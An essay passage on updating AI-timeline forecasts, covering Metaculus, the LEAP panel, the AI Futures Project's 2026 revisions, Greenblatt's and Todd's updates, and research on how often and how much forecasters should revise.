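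The Metaculus forecasters were not necessarily slow to update. If the 2020 forecast implied a constant yearly chance of AGI, it gave about a 12% chance of arrival by 2029, and by 2024 this had risen to about 50%. A rational probability that starts at p can reach a higher value q at most p/q of the time, because otherwise its average would exceed p. The limit here is 12/50, or 24%, so a rational forecaster could have made the same revision, though probably not often. People also cite this series because it moved so much, which makes the size of the revision weaker evidence of slow updating. The participants changed over the years too, so some of the shift in the forecast may not reflect anyone changing their mind.

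In the year to February 2026, the Metaculus median moved two years later, to 2033. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, each year that passes without it moves the median one year later. The other year of the shift needs a different explanation, such as disappointing progress in 2025 or a change in who was forecasting.

The LEAP expert panel provides a cleaner comparison because the same people answered the same question twice. In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The question did not ask for an AGI date. Panelists gave probabilities for levels on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

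Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of participants moved up by more than one level, 11% moved down by more than one, and 74% stayed within one level of their old answer. The institute's announcement doesn't include the panelists' reasons for these changes.

Because the forecast is for a fixed year, 2040, a rational forecaster's expected level shouldn't drift predictably. One rise in nine months is consistent with this. A rise in every later wave would be stronger evidence of predictable drift, but not proof, because all the panelists react to the same news. The 74% who moved little may have anchored on their old answers, or they may have had no good reason to change them.

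### The AI Futures Project in 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasons along with its revisions. These are the medians of two of its forecasters, Kokotajlo and Lifland:

| Time of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
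| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In April, AI Futures Project mainly cited METR's time horizons. New models had kept to the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They also noted that Anthropic's coding tool was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who had repeated their early predictions.

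In August, after adding the revenue and programmer speed-up methods, Lifland and colleagues said their timelines were only slightly shorter. Part of the change since April may come from their new assumption that nobody would deliberately slow AI down.

The November update was much larger. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone substantially slowed development. At that milestone, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given this milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

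The largest cause of the November revision was METR's report on Anthropic. METR's central estimate was that progress had doubled in pace, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% in Kokotajlo's version of their model and even lower in the other authors' versions.

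One of their revision methods was to keep only the simulated futures that matched the new speed-up estimate. This is a sound way to update if the model is right, and it gave a median of February 2027. But fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's simulations had reached such a large speed-up, so the revised date depended on the extreme outcomes of a model that had just failed a test. The median became later when they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They investigated why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

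Because METR's range is wide, forecasters should also revise less than its central estimate alone would suggest. Suppose a forecaster would give the milestone a 70% chance by the end of 2027 if METR's central estimate is right, and 40% if it is much too high. If they think there is a 60% chance that the estimate is right and a 40% chance that it is much too high, their forecast should be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40%, or 58%.

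In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) worried that some people were going "too far too fast" in response to METR's report, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. But he thought many of the revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described similar acceleration. Outsiders had reason to discount the companies' own statements before METR investigated, so those who waited for its report were not necessarily slow to update. Those who already believed the companies had less excuse for a large revision in November.

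All three of the project's 2026 revisions moved toward earlier dates. If each direction were equally likely, three revisions would all go the same way one time in four, so this is weak evidence that the forecasters were updating too slowly. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved the other way, toward later dates.

### Splitting the difference between two trends

Benjamin Todd writes that his own forecasts underestimated AI progress. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older, slower trend. His forecasts were often halfway between the two, but AI stayed on the faster trend. He also gave too little weight to the chance of further acceleration.

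Taking the midpoint between two possible trends is risky because it may fit neither. Over 21 months, an ability that doubles every seven months grows 8-fold, and one that doubles every three and a half months grows 64-fold. The midpoint, measured in doublings, is 23-fold, which is wrong by a factor of nearly three whichever trend holds. A forecaster can still use the midpoint as a median, but the range has to include both 8 and 64.

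The forecaster should then move away from the midpoint as measurements arrive. Suppose each trend starts with a 50% chance, and a single measurement is typically off by 0.7 doublings. After seven months the trends differ by only one doubling, so one measurement exactly on the fast trend raises that trend's probability to about 73%. A single such measurement would instead raise it to 84% after nine months, or 98% after fourteen. Todd says he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025, about nine months after his first forecasts. Much of his delay was therefore reasonable, although his ranges for two mathematics and programming benchmarks should have been wider.

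Todd also misread progress on a logarithmic scale. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark more like a rise from 10% to 12%, when on that scale it is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects two more points each period will predict 12% after four more periods. If the score keeps doubling each period, it will be 64%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, so projecting by doubling works only for low scores.

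### A revision with its reasons written down

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains his reasoning in enough detail for a reader to check each step.

Greenblatt had thought that larger training runs might produce very fast progress in 2025. One sign would have been a model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but none had appeared. The time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Progress was faster than before, but it had not made the large jump he had thought plausible.

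He then worked out what automation by 2029 would require. With the doubling time he expected, about 170 days, AI would reach an 80% horizon of one month in about four years. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance. Even then, he thought AI would probably need more than another year to automate research engineering, and longer to automate the rest of AI research. If the chance of automation by 2029 from that point was below 50%, this path accounted for less than 12.5 of his 15 percentage points. The rest had to come from other routes, such as a sudden breakthrough.

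A commenter asked whether Greenblatt was reacting too much to GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. That criticism would be fair if he had relied on GPT-5 alone, but he compared eight months of progress with a sign he had named beforehand. He also counted evidence that pointed the other way, because the steady progress made him more confident that the fast trend would last.

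By March 2026 he had reversed the revision. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives his new probability for the end of 2028 as a bit below 30%. He had seen little reason to update when one round of models exceeded his expectations, because some variation is normal. But the next round exceeded them again, and he saw AI complete software projects that would take people months or years. He had expected time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they now seemed to be about 20 times as long.

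The movement test suggests that Greenblatt's revisions from 25% to 15% and back were not excessive. He gives his chance of full automation as perhaps 26%, with 30% for a slightly easier milestone. The squared changes from 25% to 15% to 26% add up to 0.022. A forecaster who starts at 25% should expect a total of 0.19 by the time the answer is known, so these two revisions account for only about 12% of the expected movement.

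### Practices for revising

The best evidence on how often to revise, and by how much, comes from the Good Judgment Project's geopolitical tournament. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who worked alone on 481 questions. They predicted each person's accuracy on half of that person's questions from how they had revised their forecasts on the other half. The table shows predicted Brier scores, on a version that runs from 0 (best) to 2, for people one standard deviation below and above average on each habit:

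| Habit | Score at the low end | Score at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question (1.1 or 2.8) | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a revision (10 or 31 percentage points) | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that repeated the old number (1% or 37%) | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Forecasters who made frequent, small revisions tended to be more accurate, while those who re-entered their old number tended to be slightly less accurate. Superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 11 points on average, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points for the main group.

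A forecaster shouldn't halve every revision. People who made small revisions were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. People who revised often made first forecasts no better than anyone else's, but their final forecasts were more accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated people's final forecasts as if every revision had been 20–30% larger, the scores improved by only 0.3%, so the typical revision was about the right size or very slightly too small.

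This is compatible with Augenblick and Rabin's finding of too much movement in the same tournament, since people may have revised their estimates back and forth too often and still ended slightly too close to where they started. The researchers' article in Scientific American adds some experimental evidence. People randomly assigned to an hour of training made smaller, more frequent revisions and were more accurate. But the training also taught other skills, and half of the tournament's questions lasted 81 days or less. A timeline for the 2030s probably needs a review every few months rather than every week.

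Forecasters can guard against both anchoring and lurching by deciding in advance what a piece of evidence would mean. Greenblatt did not publish probabilities for both outcomes of his 2025 test, but these invented figures fit his revision from 25% to 15%:

| Result by August 2025 | Chance of this result | Chance of automation by 2029 if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches an eight-hour horizon | 25% | 55% |
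| No model does | 75% | 15% |

Under the martingale rule, the last column, weighted by the chance of each result, must average 25%, the forecaster's starting probability. A common mistake is to plan to go up after good news, say to 55%, but stay at 25% after bad news, which breaks the rule.

A detailed scenario can provide many such tests at once. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared "AI 2027" with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 20 months after publication would take about 31 months (20/0.65). The 65% figure depends on how they combined the predictions, since the median of the individual predictions was 84%. A later update put the pace at about 75%. This extrapolation assumes that events will keep following the scenario's path at a steady speed.

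Forecasters also need a dated log to see whether they are drifting. Each entry should give the probability of arrival by several fixed dates, because a median alone can move later merely as time passes. It should also name the cause of each change, such as new evidence, a quiet year, a different method, someone else's opinion or a new definition. Greenblatt's log of predictions showed him that his estimate of 4 times had been far too low. His probability rose from 15% to 30%, but about 4 of those 15 percentage points came from the easier definition of his second milestone.

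At each review, a forecaster can avoid anchoring on the old number by making a new estimate before looking at the log. The two estimates may differ by chance. If a person's probabilities vary randomly with a standard deviation of 8 points, two estimates made with no news between them will typically differ by about 11 points (8 × √2). The forecaster should adopt the new number if they can name the evidence behind the difference. Otherwise they should average the two, since Vul and Pashler found that averaging a person's repeated guesses at factual questions improves accuracy, especially when the guesses are some weeks apart.
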